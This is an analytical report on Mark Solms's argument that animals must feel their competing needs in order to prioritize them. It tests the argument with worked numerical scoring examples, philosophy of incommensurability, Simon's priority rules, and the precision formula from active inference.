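# Do Competing Needs Have to Be Felt to Be Prioritized?

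## The argument and the terms it uses

Animals often have several needs at once and can usually act on only one of them. A deer on a winter evening might be thirsty and losing body heat when it smells a wolf near the stream. It can go down to drink, shelter from the wind in a thicket, or run. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist at the University of Cape Town, has argued in a series of works since 2018 that an animal in this position uses feeling to decide which need comes first. On his account, the deer's fear puts safety ahead of thirst and cold. Solms also holds that the deer could not reach the same result by adding its needs together, because thirst, cold and danger differ in kind, and that this difference is why they feel different.

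Solms offers the argument as part of an answer to the "hard problem" of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why the brain's processing of information comes with any experience at all. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) replies that Chalmers looked at the wrong functions. People can perceive and learn without being aware of it, so explaining sight or memory will always leave the experience unexplained. He thinks feeling is different, because a feeling that nobody feels is hardly a feeling. Explaining what feeling does for an animal would then go a long way towards explaining why the animal has experiences. Solms also argues that feeling arises in the upper brainstem, and much of his evidence for this comes from brain damage; children born without a cerebral cortex, for example, still laugh, fuss and cry at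 appropriate moments. The argument about needs does not depend on that anatomy, so someone who places feeling in the cortex could accept every step of it.

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps a variable near its preferred level by correcting deviations. The human body, for example, keeps its core temperature between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C. A need is a variable of this kind that must stay within limits for the organism to survive, and a deficit is how far the need is from its preferred level (Solms calls this the error signal). A feeling is a conscious state, such as thirst or fear, that is good or bad for the one who has it. Its valence is only this goodness or badness, so thirst and fear are both unpleasant even though they feel different. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, describes an organism as having a model that predicts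 what it will sense, with its preferred levels built in as standing predictions. When sensation and prediction differ, the organism can revise the model or act to change what it senses.

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, connect valence to homeostasis. Movement away from a preferred level is unpleasant, movement back towards it is pleasant, and at the level itself the feeling stops. Valence therefore depends on the direction of change as well as the size of the deficit, which is why the first mouthful of water can be pleasant for an animal that is still badly dehydrated.

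### The six steps

Solms has set out parts of the argument in different places and in slightly different orders. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A complex organism has several needs. Energy, oxygen, water and temperature each have a preferred level of their own. Solms (2021), in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, adds emotional needs to the list. He treats danger, frustration and separation as deviations too, which an animal corrects by fleeing, by attacking, or by crying and searching. This is how the wolf comes to stand on the same list as the deer's thirst.

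2. The organism cannot add these needs into one total. It has to meet each in its own right, since an animal that lowered its "total need" by sleeping would still die of thirst.

3. It must therefore register each need as a separate category. A categorical variable is one whose values differ in kind and not only in amount. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, give the example of body measurements: 70 and 90 kilograms differ in amount, while weight and height differ in kind.

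4. Action is a bottleneck. A body can sweat, digest and adjust its blood pressure all at once, but it cannot eat and sleep at once, or turn left and right. So one need has to take charge of voluntary behaviour, and the body handles the others automatically as best it can.

5. Which need should take charge depends on the context, and contexts are often new. Hunger outranks fatigue up to a point, and past that point fatigue outranks hunger. Opportunity matters as well. A lecturer's bladder may fill throughout a long talk, but the lecturer typically feels it only at the end, when relief is within reach, unless the need becomes acute first.

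6. The organism therefore selects by feeling, and the categories of need are the qualities of feeling. Thirst, cold and fear feel different because they mark different needs, and whichever the animal feels is the one that currently governs its choices.

The first five steps describe a problem of control, and an engineer could accept all of them without mentioning consciousness. Step 6 introduces consciousness through two inferences, both open to question. First, Solms reasons that when no ready-made rule covers a situation, the animal has to feel its way through. This overlooks methods of choosing that are more flexible than a fixed rule but not obviously felt, such as general-purpose planning. Second, he reasons from categories to qualities, using "qualitative" to mean both different in kind and felt. Weight and height are different in kind, but keeping them in separate columns of a spreadsheet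 doesn't make them felt. The difference between needs explains why thirst and fear would have to feel different if an animal feels them at all, but not why the animal feels them.

Solms words this part carefully. In the précis he claims to have found "at least one mechanistic imperative for qualia" (the felt qualities of experience). In the 2026 paper he and his co-authors suggest only that the categorical nature of needs "might well be" the evolutionary basis of qualia. They rely on other features of feeling, above all its valence, to supply what categories alone do not.

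Solms's usual illustration of feeling one's way is a person in a burning building. Breathing is normally automatic, but in a room full of carbon dioxide the ordinary reflexes fail, and the person becomes intensely aware of needing air. Nobody has a built-in plan for escaping this particular building, so the person tries going upstairs, where the sense of suffocation gets worse, and then downstairs, where it eases. From this feeling, the person can tell whether the current plan is working soon enough to change it. The example illustrates well how a feeling could guide behaviour after one need has taken priority. It illustrates less well how that need came to take priority, because in Solms's version the need for oxygen has no serious rival.

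### How the argument developed

The 2018 paper has the multiple needs, the feelings and the unfamiliar environments, but it has no argument that needs resist addition. Solms and Friston begin instead with a quantity that active inference calls free energy. In their simplified form it is

F = ½ (e · ω · e − log ω), where e = φ(M) − ψ(Q).

Here e is the prediction error, the difference between φ(M), the sensation that an action M causes, and ψ(Q), the sensation that the organism's model predicts from its beliefs Q about the world. The precision ω is the weight the organism gives to an error based on how reliable it estimates that error to be. An organism can lower F by acting, revising its beliefs, or adjusting the precision. When it adjusts the precision, ω changes at the rate ½ (1/ω − e · e), so it stops changing when it equals one divided by the squared error. For example, if the error stays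 at 2, precision settles at 0.25, and if the error then falls to 0.5, precision rises to 4.

Solms and Friston identify consciousness with this adjustment of precision, and they describe feeling as "felt uncertainty". When events turn out as the organism expected, its confidence rises, which is good from its point of view; growing uncertainty is bad. This gives the paper an account of valence, but its account of quality is thinner. The formula has a single error term because, as a footnote explains, they lumped all the sensory errors together for clarity. In the text they give every preferred level its own pleasant and unpleasant feeling, and they speak of the "flavours" of feeling, each of which triggers its own innate behaviour. They do not explain why an animal should need flavours when one scale from bad to good might serve.

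Solms supplied an explanation a year later in a 2019 paper he wrote alone, which contains nearly the whole argument in order. He allows that an organism's values could in principle remain plain numbers, in the way that 10 is more than 9. Comparing them becomes difficult when 10 units of one need are worth more than 10 units of another, and harder still when the order reverses with time or circumstance. He proposes that organisms cope by keeping the quantities in separate compartments, which he compares to colour-coding. He also argues that the compartments keep the organism's model simple, and that a simpler model carries over better to new situations.

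In the same passage, Solms grants that evolution could conceivably have produced a set of algorithms, however unwieldy, that ranked an animal's needs correctly in every predictable situation. Several needs, separate categories and a bottleneck are therefore not enough to show that feeling is necessary. The argument has to rest on unpredictable situations, and its strength depends on how much they require of the animal.

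The book *The Hidden Spring* followed in 2021, with a fifteen-point précis for a journal symposium. In the précis Solms says outright that needs have no common denominator, and he sharpens the distinction between needs and feelings. An animal has many needs at any moment, he writes, but cannot feel them all because it cannot act on them all. Someone in terror may wet themselves without thinking about it, because the need for safety has taken priority over the need to urinate, which the body still handles by reflex. He also locates the selection among needs in the midbrain, where signals from all of them converge.

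*Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) is a transcript of online talks in which Solms went through the argument claim by claim and took questions. It is the plainest version of the argument, and it clarifies that Solms uses "affect" as an abstract name for a function and "feeling" for the subjective experience of that function. Many of his readers use the words interchangeably, and he does not always keep them apart himself.

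In the latest statement of the argument, from September 2026, Solms and nine colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether an artificial agent they are developing feels. The agent has to meet three competing needs in a simple virtual world. They sort the older material into three features of feeling. Feeling has valence from the point of view of one particular organism, as a shortage of oxygen is bad for the animal in the burning building but doesn't matter to the universe. It has quality, because needs fall into categories. It is also selective, because the organism feels only the needs that currently matter for what it does.

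A footnote in the same paper changes how one should read step 2. The authors accept that any agent must ultimately compare its possible courses of action on a single score, which in active inference is the expected free energy. They argue that the agent computes this score from a model in which the needs remain distinct. Their objection is therefore to using a simple weighted total of deficits as a guide to action, not to letting one number settle the choice.

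### Requiring feeling and being feeling

The phrase "selects by feeling" does not specify whether a need is selected before it is felt. In one passage of the 2019 paper, Solms describes the midbrain ranking the needs before feelings of hunger or thirst arise. On that description, the selection is unfelt and feeling only guides what happens next. In another passage, he writes that consciousness itself determines which uncertainties the organism must feel, and he uses "felt" and "prioritized" as equivalents. The two passages are consistent if selecting a need and feeling it are the same event, but they are hard to reconcile if the animal uses feeling to make the selection.

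The six steps can support two different conclusions. The first, which this report calls the requirement claim, is that an organism with several needs could not rank them well enough to survive in changing and unfamiliar conditions unless it felt them. A single system that ranked its needs well in new conditions and felt nothing would refute this claim.

Solms does not hold the requirement claim in that strict form. In 2018, in 2019 and again in the précis, he grants that some non-conscious mechanism could conceivably do the same job, and each time he compares feeling to legs. Walking is not the only way to get about, he says, but vertebrates that walk do it on legs, and nobody thinks the other ways make legs mysterious. This leaves a claim about natural history, that animals like us in fact set their priorities by feeling. Evidence from animals could support or undermine that claim, but a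 robot that managed without feeling would have no bearing on it.

The other conclusion is that a certain kind of prioritizing is feeling. Solms puts this identity claim most bluntly in the 2022 talks: "the prioritization of a homeostatic error signal is the feeling of that signal". The 2026 paper makes the same claim with more conditions. There, a feeling is a valenced, subjective state, distinct in quality, which the organism prioritizes over others that it does not feel. The claim rests on dual-aspect monism, a general view about mind and body. In Solms's view, what a scientist observes in the brain and what the animal feels are two appearances of one process, as lightning and thunder both come from one electrical discharge. He denies that brain processes produce experiences, just as he denies that lightning produces thunder.

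If the identity claim is right, a machine that ranks its needs in the relevant way is a candidate for having feelings rather than a counterexample to the claim. This protects the claim from the easiest objection but also makes it hard to test, because no behaviour could show that the right kind of prioritizing had happened without feeling. Solms and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that the question has to be settled by examining the agent's mechanism, whatever its behaviour.

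The identity claim is also hard to reconcile with the concession about legs. In their 2018 paper, Solms and Friston allowed that "non-conscious 'feelings'", which they described as precision-weighted prediction errors, might conceivably have done what feelings do. Yet the same paper identifies feelings with very nearly the same thing. If an unfelt copy of the mechanism is possible, the mechanism is not the whole of the feeling. Solms can reply that the unfelt alternative would work differently, as a wheel works differently from a leg. He then has to explain which differences count, and the three features in the 2026 paper are his most explicit attempt so far.

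## Why needs cannot simply be added together

Solms uses numerical examples to defend step 2, the claim that an organism cannot add its needs into one total. In the précis, an animal has 5/10 of fear and 9/10 of sleepiness. If these were amounts of the same thing, the animal would have 14/20 of "total need" and could remove most of it by sleeping, but it would then be asleep next to whatever had frightened it. In the 2026 paper, Solms and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the burning building. Someone with 8/10 of overheating and 8/10 of suffocation would have 16/20 of total need, and could lower the total by avoiding the flames and ignoring the need for air, but would then suffocate.

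The examples are a good reason not to guide behavior by simply adding up deficits. But there are many other ways to combine several deficits into a single number, and some of them give the right answer in the same situations.

### Totals and other scores

Suppose every deficit runs from 0, the preferred level, to 10, which is death. A woman in the burning building has an overheating deficit of 6 and a suffocation deficit of 9. She can go down to the cellar, which is cool but just as smoky, or up to a landing with a broken window, which is just as hot but has better air. The cellar (action A) would leave her with 1 for overheating and 9 for suffocation, written (1, 9). The landing (action B) would leave her at (6, 6). The two actions compare as follows on five scores, where lower is better.

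| Score | A: cellar (1, 9) | B: landing (6, 6) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 12 | A |
| Sum with suffocation counted double | 19 | 18 | B |
| Largest single deficit | 9 | 6 | B |
| Sum of squares | 82 | 72 | B |
| Sum of 1/(10 − deficit) | 1.11 | 0.50 | B |

Someone who minimized the plain sum would go to the cellar and stay one step from death. Under the other four scores, she would go to the landing. All five scores are single numbers, so the example rules out the plain sum but not the use of a single number.

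Counting suffocation double fixes the original case but fails when the two needs are reversed. Suppose the woman starts with 9 for overheating and 6 for suffocation, and has to choose between (9, 1) and (6, 6). The double-weighted scores are 11 for (9, 1) and 18 for (6, 6), so she chooses the lower score, (9, 1), and nearly dies of heat. The original case requires suffocation to have more than 5/3 the weight of overheating, and the reversed case requires overheating to have more than 5/3 the weight of suffocation, so no fixed pair of weights gets both cases right.

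The state (5, 5) is halfway between (1, 9) and (9, 1), so any sum with fixed weights gives it the average of their two scores. Since (5, 5) is better than (6, 6) on both needs, it must also score better, and so at least one of the two extreme states must score better than (6, 6) too. Solms and colleagues are therefore right that a simple weighted sum does not work, whatever the weights are.

The sum of squares avoids this problem because each further step away from the preferred level adds more to the score than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 adds 3, while going from 8 to 9 adds 17. The landing has the lower score, 72 against 82, in both versions of the story, and nobody has to decide beforehand which need is more important. A curved score like this can also serve as the reward for a learning agent.

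Adding squared deficits can also go wrong when there are many needs. An organism with one of its seven needs at 10, a fatal deficit, and the rest at 0 scores 100, while an organism with all seven at a tolerable 4 scores 112. This measure therefore treats death from one unmet need as better than mild discomfort in all seven. The last score in the table avoids this problem because 1/(10 − deficit) grows without limit as any deficit approaches 10, so comfort elsewhere cannot compensate for a death.

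### What context adds

Curved scores still give the wrong answer for the frightened, sleepy animal. If sleeping removes the sleepiness and leaves the fear at 5, while fleeing removes the fear and leaves the sleepiness at 9, then sleeping is better on the plain sum (5 against 9), the largest deficit (also 5 against 9) and the squares (25 against 81). The error is in the forecast, because sleeping with a wolf nearby raises the danger from 5 to 10. With that corrected, even the plain sum favours fleeing (9 against 10).

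Suppose instead that the animal is in a safe den and the fear comes from thunder. Sleeping would then leave the fear at 5 or lower, so the animal should sleep. The same formula puts fear first in one context and sleepiness first in the other, because the same action leads to different outcomes in each. The animal has to predict those outcomes, but it can compare them in the same way in both contexts. So the fact that fear trumps sleepiness only in some contexts doesn't show that no common denominator exists, as Solms takes it to.

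Another way to bring in context is to let the weights change with circumstances. The simplest version weights each need by its present deficit, so in the burning building overheating has a weight of 6 and suffocation a weight of 9. This is too mild, because the cellar scores 87 and the landing 90, so the woman still goes to the cellar. If the weights are instead the squares of the deficits, 36 and 81, the scores are 765 and 702 and she goes to the landing. Weights can also depend on things outside the body, such as the season, the distance to water or the presence of young.

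A weighted sum can reproduce any sensible choice between two such actions if the weights can vary freely enough. But an observer who may reset the weights after every choice can make a weighted sum fit nearly any behaviour, so we learn little from the claim that an animal uses one until somebody explains how the weights are set. A deer would need to have worked out, before it reached the stream, how much thirst should count when it can smell a wolf but not see it. Solms doubts that an animal could have such an answer ready for every situation. One number would be enough if it did, but that doesn't show that it could.

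One of Solms's other reasons for the separate compartments is what he calls a combinatorial explosion. An animal with eight needs, each at one of ten levels, can be in 100 million different states, and every change of surroundings multiplies the number. In the 2019 paper, he adds that an organism saves energy by attending to the need at issue rather than to its whole state.

Compartments simplify the pursuit of a need more than the choice between needs. Once suffocation has priority, the woman can judge every staircase by the air alone, but giving it priority requires comparing its urgency with that of the other needs. Eight short lists of ten levels could replace the 100 million states if needs never affected one another's priority, but Solms's own premise is that they do. A formula such as the sum of squares still covers all 100 million states without listing any of them.

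### Incommensurable and incomparable

Solms's claim that needs have no common denominator is close to one that philosophers have long debated about values. They ask whether values such as friendship and money are "incommensurable", a word they have used in several senses. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping it for values that no single scale with units can measure in the way a ruler measures length. If pleasure and fairness are incommensurable in this sense, fairness cannot be 20 units more valuable than pleasure, or three times as valuable.

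Two things are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them. Chang stresses that things can lack a common unit of value and still be comparable. A person can rank one thing above another, as in a list of priorities, without any measure of the distance between them. The Pythagoreans first used the idea of incommensurability for the side and the diagonal of a square, because the ratio of their lengths cannot be expressed in whole numbers. The diagonal is still longer than the side, and both lengths can be expressed as real numbers.

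"Incommensurable" is not used consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Andersson and Hsieh (2025) revised, calls two things incommensurable only when neither is better and they are not equally good, so its definition excludes things that can be ranked without a unit. Here the word has Chang's meaning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the best-known case of options that seem impossible to rank, which comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one. Many people feel that it is not, so the careers do not seem equal either. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but it is hard to know which, and others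 that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Chang answers that such options can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable.

Solms's argument fails if thirst and cold are like the two careers. An animal must put one need ahead of another, and Solms writes in the précis that the midbrain ranks the needs "as they must be". If no such ranking existed, feeling could not help the animal find it. Feeling might still push the animal toward one need, but the push would be arbitrary.

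There is also reason to think that needs can usually be ranked. Chang argues that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which she calls a covering consideration. There is no agreed covering consideration for comparing the lawyer with the clarinettist, because people differ about what makes a life go well. The deer's needs can be compared by how they affect its survival. Solms and colleagues say that the values of living things rest on survival and reproduction being good and death being bad. Each action gives the deer some numerical chance of surviving the night, so any two actions can be compared by that chance, even if the deer doesn't know which is greater.

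Survival even supplies a unit. Suppose that in the burning building a deficit of 6 in either need carries a 5% risk of death, that suffocation at 9 carries a 40% risk, and that overheating at 1 carries none. If the risks are independent, the woman has a 60% chance of living if she goes to the cellar and about a 90% chance on the landing. Needs are thus incommensurable as bodily quantities and commensurable as risks. Solms's fractions out of ten hide the difference. They give every need the same zero and the same top mark, but 8/10 of overheating might leave someone an hour to live and 8/10 of suffocation only a minute. Converting one into the other takes knowledge of the body and of the surroundings, and the rate of exchange changes with both. (An animal that risks its life for its young is pursuing reproduction as well as survival, which makes the calculation harder but not different in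 kind.)

Another of Chang's distinctions is closer to what Solms seems to have in mind. Two values are not substitutes when a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other. Water does not make up for air, which is presumably why Solms and colleagues call needs "non-fungible". But a single score can still cover things that cannot replace one another. For example, a shopkeeper can count pairs of shoes even though a left shoe is no substitute for a right one. The largest-deficit score in the table works the same way, because it improves only when the woman's worst need does.

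### Strict priority

Some ways of ranking needs cannot be reduced to one number. In a strict-priority, or lexicographic, ordering, each consideration counts only when all the earlier ones are tied. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. An animal with such an ordering might put air before water and water before warmth, so that no amount of water could compensate for slightly worse air. Solms leans this way in the 2019 paper when he says that internal uncertainties almost always trump external ones, and asks readers to imagine an organism that gave changes in its oxygen a low rank.

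The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued score can represent a strict-priority ordering of this kind when the quantities vary continuously. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, generalizes his proof, which for air and water goes as follows. Suppose such a score existed. Take any level of air, and consider two states with exactly that much air, one with little water and one with plenty. The state with plenty of water is better, so its score is higher, and the two scores mark out an interval on the number line. Because air has priority, both states at a slightly better level of air are better than both of these, so their interval lies entirely above the first. Every level of air therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as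 levels of air. But there are only as many fractions as counting numbers, and a continuous scale has more levels of air than that, so no such score can exist.

Debreu also helped establish exactly when a score exists. According to *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020), a complete and consistent ranking has a real-valued score if and only if it has a "countable order-dense subset". Roughly, this means there is a list of options, no longer than the list of counting numbers, such that whenever one option is better than another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. Strict priority over continuous quantities creates too many gaps in the ranking for any such list to cover.

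This is the closest mathematics comes to supporting the idea that needs have no common scale, but it supports Solms's view less than it seems to, because it depends on infinitely fine distinctions, which no brain or computer can make. If an animal distinguishes ten levels of deficit, from 0 to 9, in each of eight needs, we can write the levels side by side, highest priority first, and read them as an eight-digit number. A lower number always means a better state, and the ordering is exactly that of strict priority. Even for continuous quantities, the obstacle applies only to ordinary real numbers. Rizza, for example, discusses scores from number systems in which some amounts are so small that no multiple of them reaches a larger amount.

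An agent can also follow a strict priority without using a single number. In 1960 the economist John Chipman proposed ranking options by an ordered list of scores, in which the first score that differs between two options decides between them. Mandler treats such lists as a decision procedure and shows that an agent using a sequence of yes-or-no criteria needs only 27 of them to rank 100 million states, because each criterion can double the number of ranks. Each criterion may itself be complicated, so the right ranking may still be hard to find, but a large number of states does not by itself require a large number of comparisons. A program can go down such a list without adding anything up, and nobody would suppose that it had to feel something to do so.

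Strict priority is also a poor description of the needs that Solms discusses. A deer that always put air first would never leave a breezy ridge for the stream if the air there were even slightly worse. Hunger outranks fatigue only up to a point. Chang describes a weaker pattern, called discontinuity, in which a value takes absolute precedence only beyond a certain threshold. Air might trade off against water while the suffocation deficit is below 8, and outrank everything once the deficit passes 8. A single number can represent this pattern. For instance, the agent could sum its deficits and add 1,000 whenever suffocation is above the threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise says that trumping and discontinuity among values are both compatible with measurement in units.

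### The footnote of 2026

Solms and colleagues concede much of this in their footnote on expected free energy, where they accept a single final score. They object to weighted sums because these obscure "hard viability constraints and context-sensitive trade-offs". They say the model behind the score keeps the needs distinct and ensures that each is met in its own right.

Expected free energy is lower for actions that the agent expects to bring it to its preferred states, and also for actions that it expects to reduce its uncertainty. The part that concerns preferred states is closely related to the scores in the table. In active inference a preference is a probability: the agent treats the states it prefers as the ones it is likely to find itself in, and a state costs more the less probable it is. Suppose that an agent has a bell-shaped preference for each need, centred on a deficit of 0,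 and treats the needs as independent. The cost of a state, leaving out a constant, is then

d₁²/2s₁² + d₂²/2s₂² + …

where d is the deficit in each need and s is the amount of variation the agent tolerates in it. This is a weighted sum of squares. With s equal to 1 for both needs, the cellar costs 41 and the landing 36, which is half of the figures in the table. An agent could have preferences of a different shape, or preferences in which the needs interact. But in this simple case the agent does add its needs together after all, once it has converted each deficit into a cost.

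Like squares, the bell-shaped version can penalize one fatal deficit less than seven mild ones. Keeping the needs distinct in the model therefore does not guarantee that the agent meets each of them. The agent must also give fatal states a probability of zero, or so close to zero that nothing can outweigh the penalty. The second half of the footnote sets a substantial requirement, and meeting it depends on the shape of the preferences, not on whether the final criterion is a single number.

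In the précis, Solms wrote that needs cannot be reduced to a common denominator and must therefore be coded as categories. The main text of the 2026 paper makes a much weaker claim, that needs cannot be reduced to a simple weighted sum, which is provable for fixed weights. The change from 2019 is smaller, because Solms already allowed then that values could in principle stay plain numbers. The précis makes the strongest claim of the three, and it is the one that conflicts with the footnote if "common denominator" means any shared scale on which an agent finally compares its options.

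One part of step 2 still holds: an agent must have separate readings for separate needs, whatever it does with them afterwards. If it knew only that its total need was 15, it could not tell whether to look for air or for shade, or predict what either would do for it. This is enough to support step 3, the claim that the organism must register each need as its own category. But it gives little reason to think that needs must be felt, because every score in the table, including the plain sum, starts from two separate readings.

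## How one need takes control of behaviour

An animal that registers each need separately still has only one body to act with. In the recorded discussion *Conversation between Mark Solms, Chris Fields, and Mike Levin 3*, Solms says the order of the body's automatic adjustments doesn't matter. Needs begin to compete at what he calls the "action bottleneck", when the animal has to do something in the outside world. Solms and Friston give the example of a person whose sweating no longer cools them enough. The person has to walk somewhere cooler, and cannot walk somewhere else for water at the same time.

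The bottleneck limits actions, however, and one action can serve several needs. Suppose the deer's thirst is 8 out of 10 and its cold is 6. Writing its remaining needs as (thirst, cold), it can drink at a stream in the open and end at (0, 6), shelter in a thicket and end at (8, 0), or go to a spring in a hollow, which has less water but is out of the wind, and end at (3, 2). If thirst takes control and the deer judges each place by water alone, it will go to the stream. But the sum of squares, where lower is better, is 36 for the stream, 64 for the thicket and 13 for the spring, so the spring is easily the best.

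Solms wants one need to take charge partly because this saves computation, but the example suggests that an agent working this way can miss an option like the spring, which serves both needs. An agent that scores whole courses of action, as Solms and his colleagues describe in their 2026 footnote on expected free energy, could find the spring without first deciding which need is in charge. The bottleneck is much tighter when no action serves both needs, as with sleeping and running from a wolf.

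Even when needs do conflict, the largest deficit does not always take priority. For Solms, the ranking also depends on the animal's other needs and its opportunities, which is why a lecturer may notice a full bladder only when the talk is over. A simple rule could produce the same pattern. Under this rule, a need's priority is its deficit multiplied by how easy the need is to act on at that moment, rated from 0 to 1. If the lecturer's bladder deficit is 6, and finishing the talk has a constant priority of 2.5, the lecturer will stay until the end. Leaving in the middle of the talk is possible but embarrassing, so it rates 0.3, and the need's priority is only 1.8. At the end of the talk, leaving rates 1, and the priority rises to 6 although the bladder is no fuller. If the deficit had reached 9 halfway through, the priority would have been 2.7, and the lecturer would have walked out.

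The rule covers all three outcomes without referring to what the lecturer feels. In Solms's account, the lecturer notices the urge at about the moment it takes priority, which fits his view that people feel the need that currently has priority. But a person concentrating on a talk may also fail to notice an itch or a draught, so attention alone could explain the example.

### Simon's rule and Simon's interrupt

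Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote about competing needs long before Solms. In 1956 he argued that an organism could survive by following a simple rule, without any common scale of utility (the economist's term for how much someone values an outcome). The following example uses invented numbers to show how such a rule could work.

Suppose an animal can last 72 hours on a full store of water and 240 hours on a full store of food. Finding water never takes it more than 6 hours, and finding food never takes more than 24. It starts looking for either one when it has 30 hours of it left, and it finishes one search before starting another. In the worst case, both stores fall to 30 hours at the same moment. If the animal looks for food first, it still has at least 6 hours of water left when it finds food, which is enough time to find water. If it looks for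 water first, it still has at least 24 hours of food left, which is enough time to find food. Since either order works, the animal only has to compare each store with its own threshold, and never has to compare its thirst with its hunger.

Setting the alarms does involve a common unit. The 30 hours are the sum of the two longest searches, so whoever chose that figure had to measure both needs in hours. In a wild animal, natural selection would set the alarms, because animals whose alarms came too late would die. The animal can use the alarms without a common measure of thirst and hunger.

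The rule depends heavily on the animal's surroundings. If a drought doubles the longest search for water to 12 hours, an animal that looks for food first may have only 6 hours of water left for a search that could take 12. Each additional need also adds a search, and the rule can no longer guarantee that the animal meets every need in time once all the searches together could take longer than the store that runs out first. Solms accepts that fixed procedures could rank needs correctly in predictable situations, so he can accept Simon's rule for ordinary years while rejecting it for droughts.

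Danger doesn't fit the rule even in an ordinary year, because a wolf can attack with far less than 30 hours' warning. For cases like this, Simon argued in 1967 that a mind that pursues its goals one at a time needs some way for urgent needs to break in, and he explained emotion as an interrupt. In a computer, an interrupt is a signal that makes the processor suspend its current program, deal with something urgent and then resume the program. Similarly, a deer that hears a branch snap while drinking lifts its head and looks around, then goes back to drinking if nothing moves.

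Simon's interrupt does much of what Solms says feeling does, and both accounts start from the problem that an animal can't act on all its needs at once. The interrupt explains why fear is sudden and why it displaces whatever the animal was doing, but not why fear feels like anything. A laptop handles hundreds of interrupts a second, using priorities that engineers set in advance, and few people would say this involves feeling.

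Solms would agree about the laptop, because he does not think that prioritizing alone makes feeling necessary. In the discussion with Fields and Levin, he says that distinct felt qualities become necessary when an organism must both prioritize its responses and find out by trial and error whether a response is working. He asks whether the bacterium *E. coli* meets these conditions. Fields thinks it meets the first, because a bacterium has limited energy and cannot use all its genes at once. The genes for one response may also overlap with those for another, so that the molecular machinery reading one gets in the way of the other. He is less sure about trial and error. A bacterium's genes limit its responses, and although it can acquire new genes from its neighbours, he doesn't know whether to call that voluntary. If Fields is right about the first condition, a cell's physical layout can settle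 which need comes first, without any part of the cell ranking them.

### The midbrain as the place of selection

Solms thinks that in vertebrates the selection among needs happens mainly in the midbrain, a short stretch at the top of the brainstem. In the cycle he describes, detectors in the hypothalamus and lower brainstem monitor variables such as temperature, blood sugar and salt, and trigger reflexes when one drifts. Signals about any error the reflexes cannot correct go to the periaqueductal grey, a column of tissue around the midbrain's narrow central canal. Signals about emotional needs, such as safety and company, converge there too.

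Just above this column are the superior colliculi, which receive a simplified map of the surroundings from several senses. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker proposed in 2007 that they work with the periaqueductal grey, which monitors what the animal lacks, to match needs with opportunities, and Solms adopts the idea. Merker's "selection triangle" has a third corner, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (2021), a blog review, identifies as the midbrain locomotor region, which helps to start walking and running. In the deer, the periaqueductal grey would register thirst, cold and danger, the colliculi would mark the stream, the thicket and something moving between the trees, and the locomotor region would start the legs moving.

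In the précis, Solms writes that after a need is selected, the reticular activating system, a network in the brainstem that controls arousal, adjusts the precision, or weight, of the signals from the senses and muscles that matter for that need. These weights rise and fall with the success of the current plan. When a plan fails, its errors gain weight, which prompts the animal to try something else. The programs that serve the other needs keep steady weights and run automatically. After each round of action, the remaining error returns to the periaqueductal grey, and the cycle starts again.

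Some of the evidence that selection happens this low in the brain is behavioural. Solms cites research on rats that had their cortex removed soon after birth. They still eat, groom, swim, play and defend themselves, and the females can raise their pups, so they evidently move from one need to another without a cortex. But the operation also leaves other deep structures in place, including the hypothalamus, so these findings cannot show that the periaqueductal grey does the selecting.

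Solms singles out the periaqueductal grey because the pathways for all the needs meet there, electrically stimulating it produces intense feelings, and very small injuries in this part of the brainstem can cause coma. These findings connect the area with feeling and wakefulness, but showing that it ranks needs would require an experiment in which changing its activity changed which of two needs the animal served.

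Levin asks Solms whether there is anything special about the tissue of the periaqueductal grey. Solms replies that it has no special type of neuron and that the computation is what matters. He doesn't know whether the periaqueductal grey computes a total for the whole body, and he suggests that it only has to rank the deviations, which leaves open how it ranks them.

### What the precision formula does and does not rank

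Solms and Friston write that precision determines which errors the brain selects, so it could supply the missing ranking. But in their formula for free energy, F = ½ (e · ω · e − log ω), where e is the error and ω is its precision, precision settles at 1/e², so a larger error ends up with a lower weight. In the accompanying equations, an error affects action in proportion to ω · e. Solms says that every sensation has its own precision, so we can apply the formula separately to each need of a deer that is very thirsty and slightly cold.

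| Need | Error (e) | Precision once settled (1/e²) | Push on action (ω · e) | Push if precision stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cold | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Once precision has settled, the slight cold influences the deer's behaviour four times as much as the serious thirst. The change over time is wrong too. If thirst starts with a precision of 1, it influences behaviour strongly at first, but its precision then falls towards 0.25, so a deer that failed to find water would gradually care less about finding it.

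The value of F is no clearer a guide to which need should take priority. When precision has settled, F equals ½ + log e, so halving an error lowers F by log 2, or about 0.69, however large the error is. An agent that summed F over its needs would lower the total as much by halving a trivial deficit as by halving a nearly fatal one.

This happens because the formula uses the size of the error both to measure how far the body is from its preferred level and as the only evidence of how reliable the signal is. It therefore treats a large deficit as an unreliable signal. In real life, a reliable signal can show a large deviation. If a thermometer reads 39 °C ten times in a row, the reading is very reliable and the patient is still about two degrees too hot. A fuller model could estimate the deviation and the reliability separately. Solms and Friston present their formula as a simplification and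 say that fuller treatments would use several levels, each with its own precision.

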